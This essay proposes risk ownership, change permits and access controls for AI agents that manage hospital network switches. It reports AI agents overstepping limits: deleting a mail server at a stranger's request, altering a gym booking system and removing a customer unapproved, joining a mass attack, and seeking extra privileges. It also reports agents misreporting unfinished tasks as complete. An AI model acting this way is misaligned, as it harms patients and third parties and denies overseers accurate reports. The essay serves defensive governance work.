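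A 325-bed Austrian hospital with 17 networked medical devices and no risk management under the standard then tested the catalogue for three months. Three staff members implemented 38 of the measures and described most of the work as simple. This is encouraging because it shows that a hospital can set up a working process fairly quickly if someone tells it what to do. But the hospital chose which measures to try and used only four of the indicators. Richter and Ammenwerth acknowledge that the catalogue cannot show that a measure causes an improvement, and observe that hospitals generally assume the benefits of such risk management without reviewing them. None of these studies shows whether following the standard prevents injuries.

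Evidence on the 2021 edition is even thinner. The experts in the Delphi study mostly knew the first edition through its national versions, although a German version of the new IEC text appeared in February 2023. A more recent survey comes from Asimily, which sells risk management software for connected devices. IoT Insider reports that 43% of the hospital security chiefs surveyed named full visibility of their devices as their most urgent concern, and that a third said poor workflow and communication held back risk management. *New report highlights challenges hampering hospital connected device security* (Law, 2025) puts the sample at "dozens" of people across North America. Asimily has an obvious interest in the 43% figure, and the published results do not cover the standard. If the figure is roughly right, though, many hospitals would have trouble producing the list of assets that IEC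 requires.

### Whether the requirements are too vague

The Johner Institute says too many of the 2021 edition's requirements are banal, abstract or complicated. Its example is a requirement that a process "must ensure a communication mechanism", which nobody can verify. In the invented hospital, the network company could claim to meet it with a shared email address. The institute also complains that to comply with the chapter on operation and maintenance, a hospital has to follow a reference to the previous chapter, which leads to another, and so on. It considers the older editions much more helpful. The institute sells advice on the subject, so it gains from a standard that people find confusing, but anyone can check its examples against the text.

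There is a good case for flexibility, because a university hospital and a small clinic do not need the same process. IEC wants each organisation to adapt its existing procedures and keep the effort in proportion to its aims. One of hospitals' complaints about the first edition was that they could not tailor it to their needs. Richter and Ammenwerth judge the new edition more favourably than the Johner Institute does. They find the recommendations more concrete than those of 2010, mainly because of the annexes, but still complex to put into practice.

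Flexibility makes sense in how a hospital analyses a risk, but much less in who decides, because vagueness there lets each party assume that someone else has the job. An outsider could check some of the 2021 edition's requirements in minutes, such as appointing a risk manager and keeping a list of assets. The edition would have been stronger if it had treated the responsibility agreement the same way.

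### Making a voluntary scheme work

Hospitals can ignore the standard without immediate consequence, and executives who see no return will probably continue to do so. A voluntary scheme for AI agents would face the same problem unless hospitals had a reason to use it. One reason is self-protection. KH-IT's *Steckbrief 80001* (2016), a briefing from the German association of hospital IT managers, advises that proof of suitable risk management helps to rebut an accusation of gross negligence after an accident. Fitzgerald says that voluntary standards also tend to become mandatory after a serious incident, once a regulator points to them. A hospital that waits until then will have to do the same work in a hurry.

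With an agent, a hospital has a simpler way to get responsibilities agreed. The agent can't change anything until someone gives it access to the switches, so the hospital could refuse access until every party has signed a page stating who decides what. Signing would then be a step in the installation, which the network company has a commercial reason to finish. The page should list the duties in full rather than refer to an outside guide, which its publishers may withdraw while the agent is still running. It should divide the duties by kind of change as well as by equipment. The Irish departments could at least argue about which side of a cable a fault was on, but an agent that works on both sides can cause harm on one by changing something on the other.

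## Choosing who owns the risk when an AI agent makes the change

In the invented hospital, the clinicians know the patients, the network company controls the switches, and the agent provider knows how its agent has behaved elsewhere, but nobody knows all of this. The best arrangement is probably for a named hospital executive to accept or refuse the remaining risk to patients, for the network company to answer for what it lets the agent do, and for the agent provider to disclose every failure it knows about. Making one party own all the risk would leave that party with some risk it cannot see or cannot reduce, although there are good arguments for such simpler arrangements.

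### Fitting the standard's roles to an agent

Most of the roles in the 2010 edition of the hospital network standard fit the parties in the invented hospital:

| Role in the standard | Party in the invented hospital | How well the role fits |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible organization | The hospital | Well, if the hospital knows the agent is there |
| Top management | The hospital's executives | Well |
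| Risk manager | A person the executives appoint | Well, but the agent cannot hold the post |
| Medical device manufacturer | The monitor maker | Well, though it cannot see the agent's changes |
| Provider of other information technology | The network company, the agent provider and perhaps the model developer | Poorly |

The standard has no role for a deployer. It treats the network company as a supplier of information and services, although the company also decided to put an agent on the switches and chose what the agent could change.

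The standard defines the risk manager as a person, which rules out an agent. An agent could still do much of the work, such as collecting device documents or comparing a proposed change with the monitor manufacturer's delay limit. But top management must choose a risk manager for their qualifications and competence, and be able to ask them afterwards why they approved a change. An agent that approved its own merge would add no protection, because the same mistake would cause both the change and the approval.

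Kielty's account left it unclear who accepts residual risk. *What Does IEC 80001-1 Mean to You*, a 24x7 Magazine article by two engineers from Boston hospitals, lists "accepting residual risk on behalf of top management" among the tasks that top management must assign. In the process it describes, residual risks also go to top management for approval. A hospital's risk owner is therefore an executive or someone the executives have authorized to accept the risk.

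### Why an agent provider is an unusual supplier

A switch vendor can give a hospital most of the information the standard calls for. According to 24x7 Magazine, the list includes operating requirements, known incompatibilities, software errors and recalls. The information stays accurate because a switch behaves much the same way until someone installs new software on it.

An agent provider cannot offer an equally complete description because its product chooses what to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that agents may act differently even when their instructions appear identical. This is partly because a model's output is somewhat random and the agent's surroundings differ each time. The provider can still list the actions the agent can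 take, which of them it has tested, on what kind of network, and how they failed.

The agent may also change without anyone at the hospital installing anything. If the agent uses a model that runs on the model developer's computers, the developer can replace that model overnight. An agent that previously left medical segments alone might then start merging them. The standard's change procedure starts when someone proposes a change, but nobody at the hospital or the network company would know there was one to propose.

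The maker of a bedside monitor has to state the monitor's intended use, so a hospital can recognise misuse. An agent's stated purpose may be as broad as keeping a network healthy, which would cover merging two congested segments. 24x7 Magazine reads the standard as making IT suppliers accept some of the risk if they market a product as suitable for a medical network. A provider that sells its agent to businesses in general has made no such claim. Before the agent starts work, the hospital should ask the provider to state in writing whether it is suitable for switches that carry patient alarms.

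### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Philosophers say there is a "responsibility gap" when nobody seems to be to blame for a harm because nobody could foresee or control what the machine did. In the "problem of many hands", many people contributed to the harm, and each can point out that their own part was small or looked reasonable at the time. When several people could prevent a harm, they need to agree beforehand on who will do so, but if nobody could prevent it, the most they can do is agree on who will bear the loss.

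*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave on isolated machines. One agent deleted its owner's mail server because someone other than the owner had asked it to. Shapira and colleagues name five candidates for the blame, without choosing between them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers of the agent software who gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, and the company that trained the model.

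Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think the word "autonomous" makes such cases look more mysterious than they are. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without instructions at each step. In Kant's moral philosophy, an autonomous being chooses its own principles and can answer for them. Someone who attributes an accident to an agent's autonomy switches from the engineering meaning to the moral one, and stops asking who set the agent's permissions, who trained it and who decided to use it.

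People often answer for a danger without having predicted the exact accident. A nurse who leaves a drug cupboard unlocked is responsible without knowing who will open it. The same reasoning applies to the network company, even if nobody there foresaw the merge and deciding to let an agent manage switches is not the same as deciding to merge two segments. The company knew, or could have found out in an afternoon, that its agent was able to merge segments. The invented case is therefore mostly a problem of many hands. No single actor controls every link in the chain, as Medsker and Virmani accept, but the parties could have solved the problem in advance by dividing the work. A true gap in responsibility would remain for a failure that no reasonable test could have revealed, and somebody has to accept that risk before the agent starts.

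### Whether the deployer should own everything its agent does

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) makes the best case for holding the deployer responsible. Burgess begins with the rule that nobody can make a promise on behalf of anybody else. A model developer can promise to answer questions, but it cannot promise that the answers will suit a particular hospital. Whoever receives an answer is free to ignore it, and under what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, responsibility lies with the party that receives something and could have refused it. The model only suggested the merge, and the network company's agent carried it out, so the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility.

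Practical reasons support the same conclusion. The deployer chooses the agent's task, sets its permissions, can switch it off, and saves money by using it. An injured person also needs somebody to complain to, and the deployer is much easier to identify than a company on another continent that trained the model.

Who owns the risk also matters to outsiders, as a small case from August 2026 shows. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. That customer had no dealings with the assistant's maker and no way to refuse. In its notice about the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) put the burden on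 users, advising them to limit agents to low-risk tasks and not to give them broad access.

But Burgess's principle also extends past the deployer to the hospital, which receives the network company's service and could have refused it or arranged a second network. Burgess accepts this and gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. In a hospital, the end user may be a patient under anaesthetic, who cannot choose another network. The principle works between companies that can refuse each other's services, and it shouldn't be applied beyond them.

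Burgess also leaves the provider responsible for "serious bugs". This exception is sensible, but it reopens the dispute. After a death, the network company would call the merge a serious bug, and the provider would reply that the agent had relieved congestion as advertised.

### Faults that only the provider can find

Some faults are so rare that a single customer is unlikely to see them. Suppose an agent forgets to carry over a priority rule in one of every 10,000 merges. A network company whose agent makes 50 merges a year would expect to see this once in 200 years. A provider with 1,000 such customers would expect to hear of about five cases a year if the customers report them. The provider could then repair the fault for everyone, which the network company can't do even for itself, except by avoiding merges.

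Agent providers and model developers should be responsible for the faults that only they can find or fix. The Australian Signals Directorate divides the work similarly. It addresses its advice on training, adversarial testing and rolling agents back to earlier versions mainly to developers and vendors, and its advice on monitoring and permissions mainly to vendors and operators. A provider can also spread the cost of testing across all its customers, which a hospital cannot do.

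The provider would reply that it knows nothing about the wards. Its merge works on office networks, and its laboratory tests would not reveal that a particular segment carries heart alarms. If it had to pay for every injury, it might forbid medical use in its terms of sale. A network company that failed to read those terms would run the agent in the hospital anyway, with less information than before.

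A duty to disclose meets most of this objection. If the provider knew of a failure, or would have found it with the tests it claimed to have done, and did not disclose it, the provider should be responsible for the result. If it disclosed the failure and the network company went ahead anyway, the network company should be responsible. The duty has to cover near misses as well as injuries, because a dropped priority rule usually does no harm on an office network. It should also cover what the provider learns after the sale, because most of what it knows about rare faults will come from customers who found them by accident.

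The model developer is harder to bind because it has no contract with the hospital and may have millions of customers. The provider can use its contract with the developer to pay for a fixed version of the model or to require notice before the model is replaced. A provider that can get neither should have to disclose that, because it cannot promise to warn the hospital before the model changes.

### One operator for every change

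Another approach is to make the infrastructure operator own the risk of every change to its network, whoever or whatever makes it. In the invented hospital, the network company is both operator and deployer, so it would own the risk whether responsibility went to the operator or the deployer. The choice would matter if the monitor maker deployed its own agent to tune the monitor segment. The network company would then own the risk as operator under this approach, while the monitor maker would own it if responsibility went to the deployer.

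The argument for making the operator own the risk is that somebody has to see all the changes together, and only the operator could notice if agents belonging to different companies made changes that clashed. Agents may also affect each other in unplanned ways. *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an incident during OpenAI's security tests in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Tsipursky concludes that limits on each agent may not limit what a group of agents can do. Tsipursky runs a risk consultancy, but the point holds for any network on which several suppliers run agents.

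Burgess's principle also supports assigning the risk to the operator, because whoever configures a switch decides whether it accepts an agent's command. If the monitor maker's agent could change the shared switches, the network company must have given it access.

The operator can own only what it can see and refuse, though. A supplier may have its own password to equipment that the operator has never checked, which is plausible in hospitals where nobody owns the wall sockets. An operator that had to answer for every change might also refuse useful ones, including urgent security patches. And the network company still doesn't know which patients would be in danger if an alarm were late. It makes sense for the operator to own the process by which changes reach the network, including the power to reject them, but not the decision on how much danger patients should face. (Operators with several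 customers have a harder version of this problem.)

### Making the agent itself answerable

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that societies could give some AI agents legal duties. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could face penalties without having a vote or being conscious. It draws on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim. Nobody believes the ship did wrong. Courts arrest it because it is in the harbour, while its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

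Medsker and Virmani's objection to the word "autonomous" doesn't really answer this proposal, since Leibo and colleagues don't claim that agents are moral beings. They are considering agents without owners, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If such a program harmed someone, a court could seize its money or shut it down.

The hospital's agent is different because its owner has an address and a contract. A seized ship is also worth a great deal, whereas a court that seized the agent would get one copy of a program that its provider can copy again for almost nothing. Making the agent legally liable might even benefit the network company, which could point the injured patient towards a defendant with no money. A compulsory deposit or insurance policy for each agent would solve that, but the network company could buy the same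 insurance in its own name. Most of the paper's writers work for Google DeepMind, which develops AI models and would benefit from a rule that moved liability from companies to agents.

As part of their proposal, Leibo and colleagues want every agent to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it and trace what it does. This would be useful in a hospital. If the log shows only that "admin" merged two network segments, the hospital cannot tell whether a person or an agent did it. Giving each agent its own identity in the logs takes little work and makes it much easier to hold the right company responsible.

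### What governments recommend

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure on 14 November 2024. The framework proposes voluntary responsibilities for five groups, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists cloud and computing providers, AI developers, and infrastructure owners and operators among them. These groups are too broad to settle a dispute in the invented hospital. The agent provider and the model developer would presumably both count as AI developers, and the hospital and the network company could each claim or deny being the operator.

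The framework's current status is doubtful. The law firm Alston & Bird says it complements several earlier government measures, including Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not automatically cancel the framework, which is voluntary, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists it on its web page *Partner AI Publications*. But the page is undated, so it is weak evidence that DHS still promotes the framework. A hospital can borrow the idea of separate roles without relying on the framework as current policy.

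Agencies from seven countries wrote more recent advice together, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the valves in a water plant. A hospital's office network is not operational technology, but some of the devices connected to it, such as infusion pumps, arguably are. *Principles* states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and that large language models, the kind of AI behind most current agents, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such systems.

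The organisations involved have to settle which humans are responsible. CISA recommends that infrastructure owners agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any contractor that integrates or manages the system, partly to avoid confusion after an accident. It is more specific about vendors, who should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to the security weaknesses they normally report. They should also explain where the models in their products run and let the operator control when AI features are on or off. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which sell network products, contributed to the guidance, so the industry probably doesn't consider these demands unreasonable. Vendors are not obliged to meet them, however, so a hospital that wants them met has to put them in a contract.

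The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A hospital following this advice would keep the agent off any switch that carries alarms, and would need no agreement about who owns the risk of a merge. This is the safest choice, and a small hospital with few technical staff should probably make it. If a hospital decides otherwise, its risk owner should record the reasons, because people will ask for them after an injury.

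### Naming the person who accepts the risk

Wang and Liu (2026) describe a risk owner more exactly in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*. Their term "Responsibility Anchor" means an identifiable person or organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject the residual risk of a change. An agent can carry out a change and be recorded as having done so, but it can never be an anchor, so a company that goes from one agent to twenty gains no anchors by doing so.

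Wang and Liu would identify the anchor from written rules, technical permissions and what people do in practice. Suppose the invented hospital names its medical director as the risk owner. Her job description allows her to refuse an agent access to the switches, but the network company's system does not wait for her approval, and staff have always treated her signature as a formality. Then the hospital has no working risk owner. If the chief executive can overrule her whenever the budget is tight, the chief executive is the real risk owner.

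Some changes need more than one anchor. Wang and Liu write the condition as a logical "and" over everyone whose acceptance is mandatory. For a change x that affects both patients and the network, it would be:

Accept(x) = Accept_hospital(x) ∧ Accept_network(x)

If the network company accepts the merge and the medical director has not replied, the change is pending and must wait. If the medical director has left and nobody has replaced her, the problem is more serious because nobody can validly accept the merge. A system that records only "not approved" would hide this difference, and a manager in a hurry might treat the empty post as a formality still to be completed.

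The proposal comes from software engineering, and Wang and Liu present it as a theory that others still have to test. It leaves out deputies and emergency overrides, so a hospital would have to add a deputy for each anchor and a rule for emergencies. Networks fail at night, and waiting until morning for a signature on a repair could be more dangerous than the change itself. Still, the distinction between doing the work and accepting the risk is useful, and it fits the medical standard better than assigning both to one party.

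### An agreement for the invented hospital

The agreement below covers eight duties. It uses the same letters as the earlier chart for a planned upgrade, where R marks who does the work and A marks who answers for the result.

| Duty | Medical director | Risk manager | Network company | Agent provider | Monitor maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List what depends on the switches | I | A | R | I | C |
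| Disclose tested actions and known failures | I | I | C | A and R | I |
| Give notice of model updates | I | I | I | A and R | I |
| Grant the agent access | C | C | A and R | C | I |
| Accept or refuse the residual risk | A and R | C | C | C | C |
| Monitor the agent's changes and the delay of alarms | I | A | R | C | C |
| Stop the agent | I | R | A and R | C | I |
| Report incidents | I | A | R | R | R |

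The hospital's risk manager is accountable for the list of dependencies because only the hospital can tell which bed a switch port serves and which patient is in that bed. The network company does most of the survey, since it can see what is plugged in, and the monitor maker advises on what each device needs. The hospital should pay for the survey. If the network company paid, it would have a reason to finish quickly and miss the sockets that nobody owns.

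The agent provider is responsible for disclosure because it has the test results and hears from other customers. Only the provider can keep the agent on a fixed version of the model, so it is also responsible for announcing updates. It should give the network company enough notice to repeat the important tests, perhaps two weeks for an ordinary update. An urgent security fix may have to be installed sooner, in which case the agent should be limited to making recommendations until someone has tested the fix. A provider with hundreds of customers can afford this work, but a young company may have little money to pay for an injury, so the hospital should ask to see the provider's insurance before signing.

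The network company is responsible for access because it holds the passwords and profits from the agent's work. It should keep a page for each agent, modelled on Tsipursky's "authority map", that names an accountable human owner and lists the systems the agent may reach and the actions it may take with and without approval. What those limits should be needs to be decided separately. The named owner should have the authority to take the agent out of service, because a junior engineer without it would be blamed for something they couldn't stop.

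The medical director accepts or refuses the residual risk on behalf of top management. She can ask clinicians what a late alarm would mean on each ward, which the network company cannot judge, and she has no reason to care about that company's labour costs. She is a better choice than the hospital's chief information officer, who would find it harder to refuse after promising savings from the agent. She can't meaningfully own the risk without a budget, because refusing it may require the hospital to buy separate switches.

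Wang and Liu point out that a RACI chart can record who is accountable without showing whether one person can overrule another. In the row on access, the medical director is only "consulted", so the network company could hear the director's objections and go ahead anyway. The agreement therefore needs a sentence beneath the table saying that the network company may not grant or widen access until the medical director has accepted the residual risk in writing, and that silence counts as refusal.

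Monitoring is the duty the network company would most like to control entirely. It sees every change on the switches, but it would be judging its own agent, and its contract rewards uptime rather than prompt alarms. The hospital's risk manager should therefore be accountable for the result and pay for a device that sends test alarms and measures how long they take. The agent's own report is not enough, because in several cases Shapira and colleagues studied, agents reported that a task was complete when the system's state showed otherwise. The agent in the hypothetical hospital also checked its own merge and found nothing wrong.

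Stopping the agent has to be quick, so both the network company and the risk manager can do it without asking anyone. The network company is accountable because its engineers are on duty around the clock and must take over the agent's work once it stops. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) similarly lets authorised government staff pause or stop an agent if risks emerge. In a hospital, the parties should practise stopping the agent before they need to. The agent may be halfway through a change when somebody stops it, and a half-finished merge could be worse than a finished one, so the agent provider should explain beforehand what state the network will be in after a stop.

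The network company, the agent provider and the monitor maker all report incidents, but the risk manager is responsible for combining their reports. The network company may know only that a queue was full at 3 pm, and the ward may know only that a nurse arrived late. Neither fact looks like an incident caused by an agent until somebody compares the times. The risk manager should also send the finding to the agent provider, who can then warn other hospitals.

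The agreement would probably have prevented the merge. The provider's disclosure would have shown that it had tested merges only on office networks, and the list of dependencies would have shown, say, 40 monitors behind the switches. The medical director could then have refused to let the agent merge any segment with a monitor on it, and the network company would have had to remove the agent's permission to do so before it started work. She would not have needed to know how the agent chooses its actions. But if the survey had missed the monitors, she would have accepted the risk unknowingly, and signing the agreement would not have protected anyone.

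## Deciding which changes an agent may make alone

A hospital can reasonably let an agent make a change alone if people have already assessed that type of change, set limits on it and accepted the risk of the agent repeating it. The 2010 edition of the hospital network standard provides a document for this, called a change permit. Permits suit agents because nobody can assess 200 changes a day one at a time. But a permit covers known types of change, and an agent can combine several permitted steps into a change that nobody has assessed. An agent's permit should therefore state both which steps the agent may take and what must stay true of the network after every change.

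### How a change permit works

Without a permit, a change goes through assessment, approval, implementation, go-live and review. Suppose the network company in the invented hospital wants to replace the link between two switches. Staff first work out which devices use the link and what could go wrong. Under IEC's step-by-step guide, they should complete ten steps of risk work, from identifying hazards to reporting the overall residual risk, before going ahead with a change. The risk manager approves the change, and engineers install and test the new link. At go-live, the link starts carrying real traffic. Afterwards, staff review whether it works as expected.

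IEC defines a change permit as a document that results from risk management and allows a specified change, or type of change, within stated constraints and without further risk management. The hospital assesses the risk once and relies on that assessment each time it makes a change the permit covers. ISO's self-assessment guide lists a "decision on how to apply risk management" just before go-live, which is a natural point to check whether an existing permit covers the change.

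The permit replaces only the new assessment. The standard still requires controlled tracking and review of all changes to the network, so an agent with a permit must record each change. This should be easy, since the self-assessment guide accepts a live database as the record of the network's configuration.

Go-live is harder to keep as a separate step. Engineers can test a new link before any patient's data crosses it, but a command that an agent enters on a working switch takes effect immediately. Unless the agent tries the command on a simulated network first, nobody has a chance to stop the change before it goes live.

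A hospital shouldn't issue a permit just because a change seems routine. AAMI asks hospital executives to imagine a seemingly harmless network upgrade that stops the monitors in a children's intensive care unit, or a routine software patch that stops every infusion pump at once.

Whoever accepts the risk in a permit accepts it for every change the agent makes under that permit. In its current edition, IEC (2021) recommends that a hospital's risk management plan set criteria for both individual risks and the overall residual risk. The overall criterion matters more for an agent, because a risk that is negligible in one change may be unacceptable across the 73,000 changes that the invented hospital's agent makes in a year.

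### Standard changes and the FDA's plans

IT departments already have something similar called a standard change, which is a common, low-risk change that managers approve in advance and that follows a written procedure. Examples include resetting a password or setting up a new employee's laptop. The IEC adapted its definition of change management from the international standard for IT service management, so a network company should find the change permit familiar.

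A change's good record in offices does not show that it is safe on a ward. The network company might have restarted thousands of office ports without a complaint, but the same restart on a ward could disconnect a bedside monitor. The company probably has a list of standard changes already, and it would be a mistake to copy that list into the permit.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a closer equivalent for medical devices that contain AI. If a company retrains its software for reading heart scans after selling it, a significant change would normally need a new FDA review. With a predetermined change control plan, the company describes its intended changes in advance, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. According to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, the plan defines the permitted changes, how the company will test each type, and how the changes relate to monitoring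 and corrective action after the sale.

| | Change permit | Standard change | Predetermined change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Changes to a network with medical devices on it | Common IT changes | Changes to an AI-enabled medical device |
| Who approves it | The hospital | IT management | The FDA |
| Basis for approval | An assessment of risks, including risks to patients | Low risk and a known procedure | A review of the planned changes and their tests |

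The hospital should require a test for each type of change, as the FDA does, because IEC's definition of a permit includes constraints but not tests. The agent is not a medical device, so the FDA will not serve as an outside reviewer of the permit, and the people who approve it may be the ones who hoped to save money with the agent.

*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* also describes how hospitals typically update the software on such devices. They decide in advance what would make them roll an update back, test it before release and again locally, give it to a small group, monitor it closely, and then install it everywhere. An agent could do the same with a network change by trying it on one office switch and waiting an hour before changing the others.

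### Where permits work well and where they fail

If a person needed 15 minutes to assess each change, 200 changes a day would take 50 hours. A permit lets people assess each type of change just once. Software can also enforce a permit more consistently than people can. For example, an access system can block every command that breaks a rule against changing two switches at once, which a tired engineer may forget.

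A permit covers each type of change separately, but the danger may lie in the combination. Suppose the permit allows the agent to move a port from one segment to another, to delete segments that have no ports, and to delete priority rules that no longer match any traffic. Each permission is reasonable on its own. The agent finds the router congested and moves the 40 monitors' ports into the office segment, one by one. The monitor segment is now empty, so the agent deletes it. The rule that gave alarms priority referred to that segment and now matches nothing, so the agent deletes the rule too. The agent has now carried out the whole dangerous merge using only changes the permit allows.

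A careful person writing a list of forbidden steps would have included moving monitor ports, but the next combination of steps may be harder to foresee. Hochstein argues that agents pursue goals in unexpected ways, and that better models will make their behaviour more complex rather than more human. If that is right, such a list will never be complete.

It is safer to write down conditions that must hold after every change, whatever steps the agent took. For the invented hospital, the conditions might be that every monitor stays in the monitor segment, every shared switch has the alarm priority rule, and a test alarm reaches the central station on time. The agent's first move of a monitor port would break one of these conditions, so the access system could refuse it. The conditions will have gaps too, because people can only write down needs they know about. But patients' needs change more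 slowly than an agent's methods, so the list should be shorter and last longer.

### Listing what depends on the network

Before anyone can write a permit, the hospital needs a list of the safety-critical systems that depend on the network. In *Using IEC80001-1 to assess a hospital's Medical IT-Network risk management practice*, Hegarty, MacMahon and colleagues examined a 40-bed critical care unit at St James's Hospital in Dublin. The unit's clinical information system had run for ten years with very little downtime, but the hospital had not clearly documented which jobs belonged to clinical engineering and which to the IT department. After the assessment, the two groups together mapped every technical component of the network.

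The assessment also led staff to check the power supplies, and they discovered that some network components had no battery backup. A list of ports and monitors would not have shown this. The invented hospital's list should therefore include every switch, link, server and power supply that an alarm depends on between the bedside and the nurse. It should also record the monitor maker's limits on delay and loss, and the route that alarms take if the main one fails.

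The list will go out of date whenever someone moves a monitor to another ward. An agent can compare the list with the connected devices every night and report any differences. Until someone identifies an unknown device, the agent should treat it as safety-critical.

### Sorting changes by their consequences

The hospital then sorts the possible changes by whether the agent can reverse them, how far they reach and how they could affect the systems on the list. In *Who Owns the Blast Radius When AI Acts Alone?* (IT Business Net, 2026), Hemakumar Subramanian, an infrastructure executive at the consultancy Brillio, proposes a simpler scheme based on risk and reversibility. An agent could make low-risk, reversible changes alone, such as restarting a faulty service. It would need a person's approval for high-impact changes, such as rerouting a lot of traffic, and always for irreversible ones. Subramanian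 cites an incident in which an automated system deleted and rebuilt infrastructure, causing hours of downtime.

This works for an ordinary business, but reversibility can mislead a hospital. An engineer can reverse a bad setting in a minute and leave the switch exactly as it was, but if a patient's heart stopped during that minute and the alarm didn't arrive, nobody can reverse the delay in treatment. The effect on safety-critical systems should therefore override the other two considerations:

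| Change | Can the agent reverse it? | How far it reaches | Possible effect on alarms | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart an office port | Yes, in seconds | One computer | None | The agent |
| Limit the bandwidth of office backups | Yes, in seconds | The office segment | Probably faster alarms | The agent |
| Restart a shared switch | No, the restart has to finish | Every device on the switch | No alarms for several minutes | An engineer, after warning the ward |
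| Merge the two segments | Only with a saved configuration | The whole hospital | Late alarms on every ward | Nobody, unless the medical director accepts the risk |

The answers depend on the dependency list being accurate. If a port labelled as an office port actually serves the screen where nurses watch the alarms, restarting it belongs in a different row.

### Limits on rate, time and place

Even a harmless type of change needs a limit on how often the agent makes it. Subramanian points out that people take minutes or hours between configuration changes, while agents act in milliseconds. Suppose the hospital needs ten minutes to notice that alarms are late. An agent that makes a change every 30 seconds will have made another 20 by then, and the engineers will have to work out which one caused the delay. If the agent waits ten minutes between changes, they will probably have only one or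 two to examine.

The permit should also limit how many times the agent may try the same repair, since Hochstein fears that repeated attempts will make some outages worse. Requiring the agent to stop after two failed attempts would prevent much of this, although the engineers would still have to deal with both failures.

A change window is an agreed period for making changes, and IEC's step-by-step guide includes an example form for one. Many IT departments choose the night because fewer people are using the network. But hospital patients need their monitors all night, and fewer staff are there to notice a late alarm, so ward staff should help choose the hours.

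Limits on where the agent may make changes should name particular switches and ports, because a phrase like "non-critical equipment" leaves the agent to decide what is critical. The permit should also forbid changing an alarm's main route and its backup on the same day. Otherwise, a slow-acting fault could affect both routes before anyone notices it.

### A back-out plan that works during a failure

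A back-out plan has to work when the network is already failing. If the only copy of the old configuration is on a server that a failed switch has cut off, nobody can use it. IEC's 2021 edition requires a hospital to ensure that it can recover its risk management file after a failure, and the back-out plan should have the same protection. A printed copy in the engineers' office would help.

Some switches can restore the previous configuration automatically unless they receive a confirmation within a set time. This suits an agent because a change that cuts the agent off from the switch also prevents the confirmation, so the switch undoes the change. The confirmation should come from a successful test alarm, so that an agent cannot confirm its own mistake.

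Engineers should time the whole procedure on a spare switch before the permit starts. They also need to check that the clinical systems recover, and checking the switch settings is not enough. When St James's Hospital installed its clinical information system, staff set medical devices to produce known values and checked them against the users' screens. The invented hospital could test alarms the same way after each practice run.

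Restoring an old configuration can also erase useful changes that the agent made later, such as a security fix. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more of these changes engineers will lose or have to redo by hand, which is another reason to limit how quickly the agent makes changes.

### Tying the agent to a person's authority

An agent with its own powerful account can do whatever the account allows, and it may be unclear who authorised it. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe how Microsoft avoids this on the network that connects its data centres. Each operation carries the identity of the person who delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and details of the situation, such as the incident that prompted it. The agent can do only what all three permit:

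Access = what the person may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the situation allows

If an engineer may change 50 switches, the agent's role covers 20 of them, and the rules for the current incident allow changes to two of those, the agent can change only those two. The system checks the request at five levels: the platform, the tool, the operation, the values the agent enters and the circumstances. For example, a rule about circumstances could allow a tool only during an active incident and on no more than ten devices.

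In the hypothetical hospital, the network company's duty engineer would delegate the work to the agent. The engineer's account should not be able to merge network segments either, because otherwise only the agent's own restrictions would prevent a merge.

Microsoft's method requires the person to have an active session, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge can make agents unavailable for incidents outside working hours. The invented network company has engineers on duty around the clock, so one of them could log in for each shift. At a small hospital without night staff, the agent could not make changes until morning. If the system accepted an absent person's authority, the agent could act overnight, but that person would not be there to supervise it.

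The person named in a permit may also leave. At St James's, Hegarty and colleagues found that responsibilities often belonged to an individual more than to a department, which caused difficulties when staff moved on. The permit should name both the post and its holder, and it should lapse when the post is empty. Delegating access to an agent is different from reviewing its changes, and how much a human reviewer can answer for is a separate question.

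### What Microsoft's results show

Malik and colleagues report that the system governed more than 20 agents for eight months without one write that the rules did not allow. It detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set because they hallucinated abilities. Something outside the agent therefore has to enforce its limits, since telling the agent about them is not enough.

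But the agents had very little freedom to make dangerous changes. They could write to some monitoring and office systems, but the rules barred them from writing to network devices or the core platform. When an agent identified a repair, it passed the job to a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that people had written, reviewed and tested. The zero shows that the barriers held, as far as Microsoft could detect, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if agents could configure switches directly.

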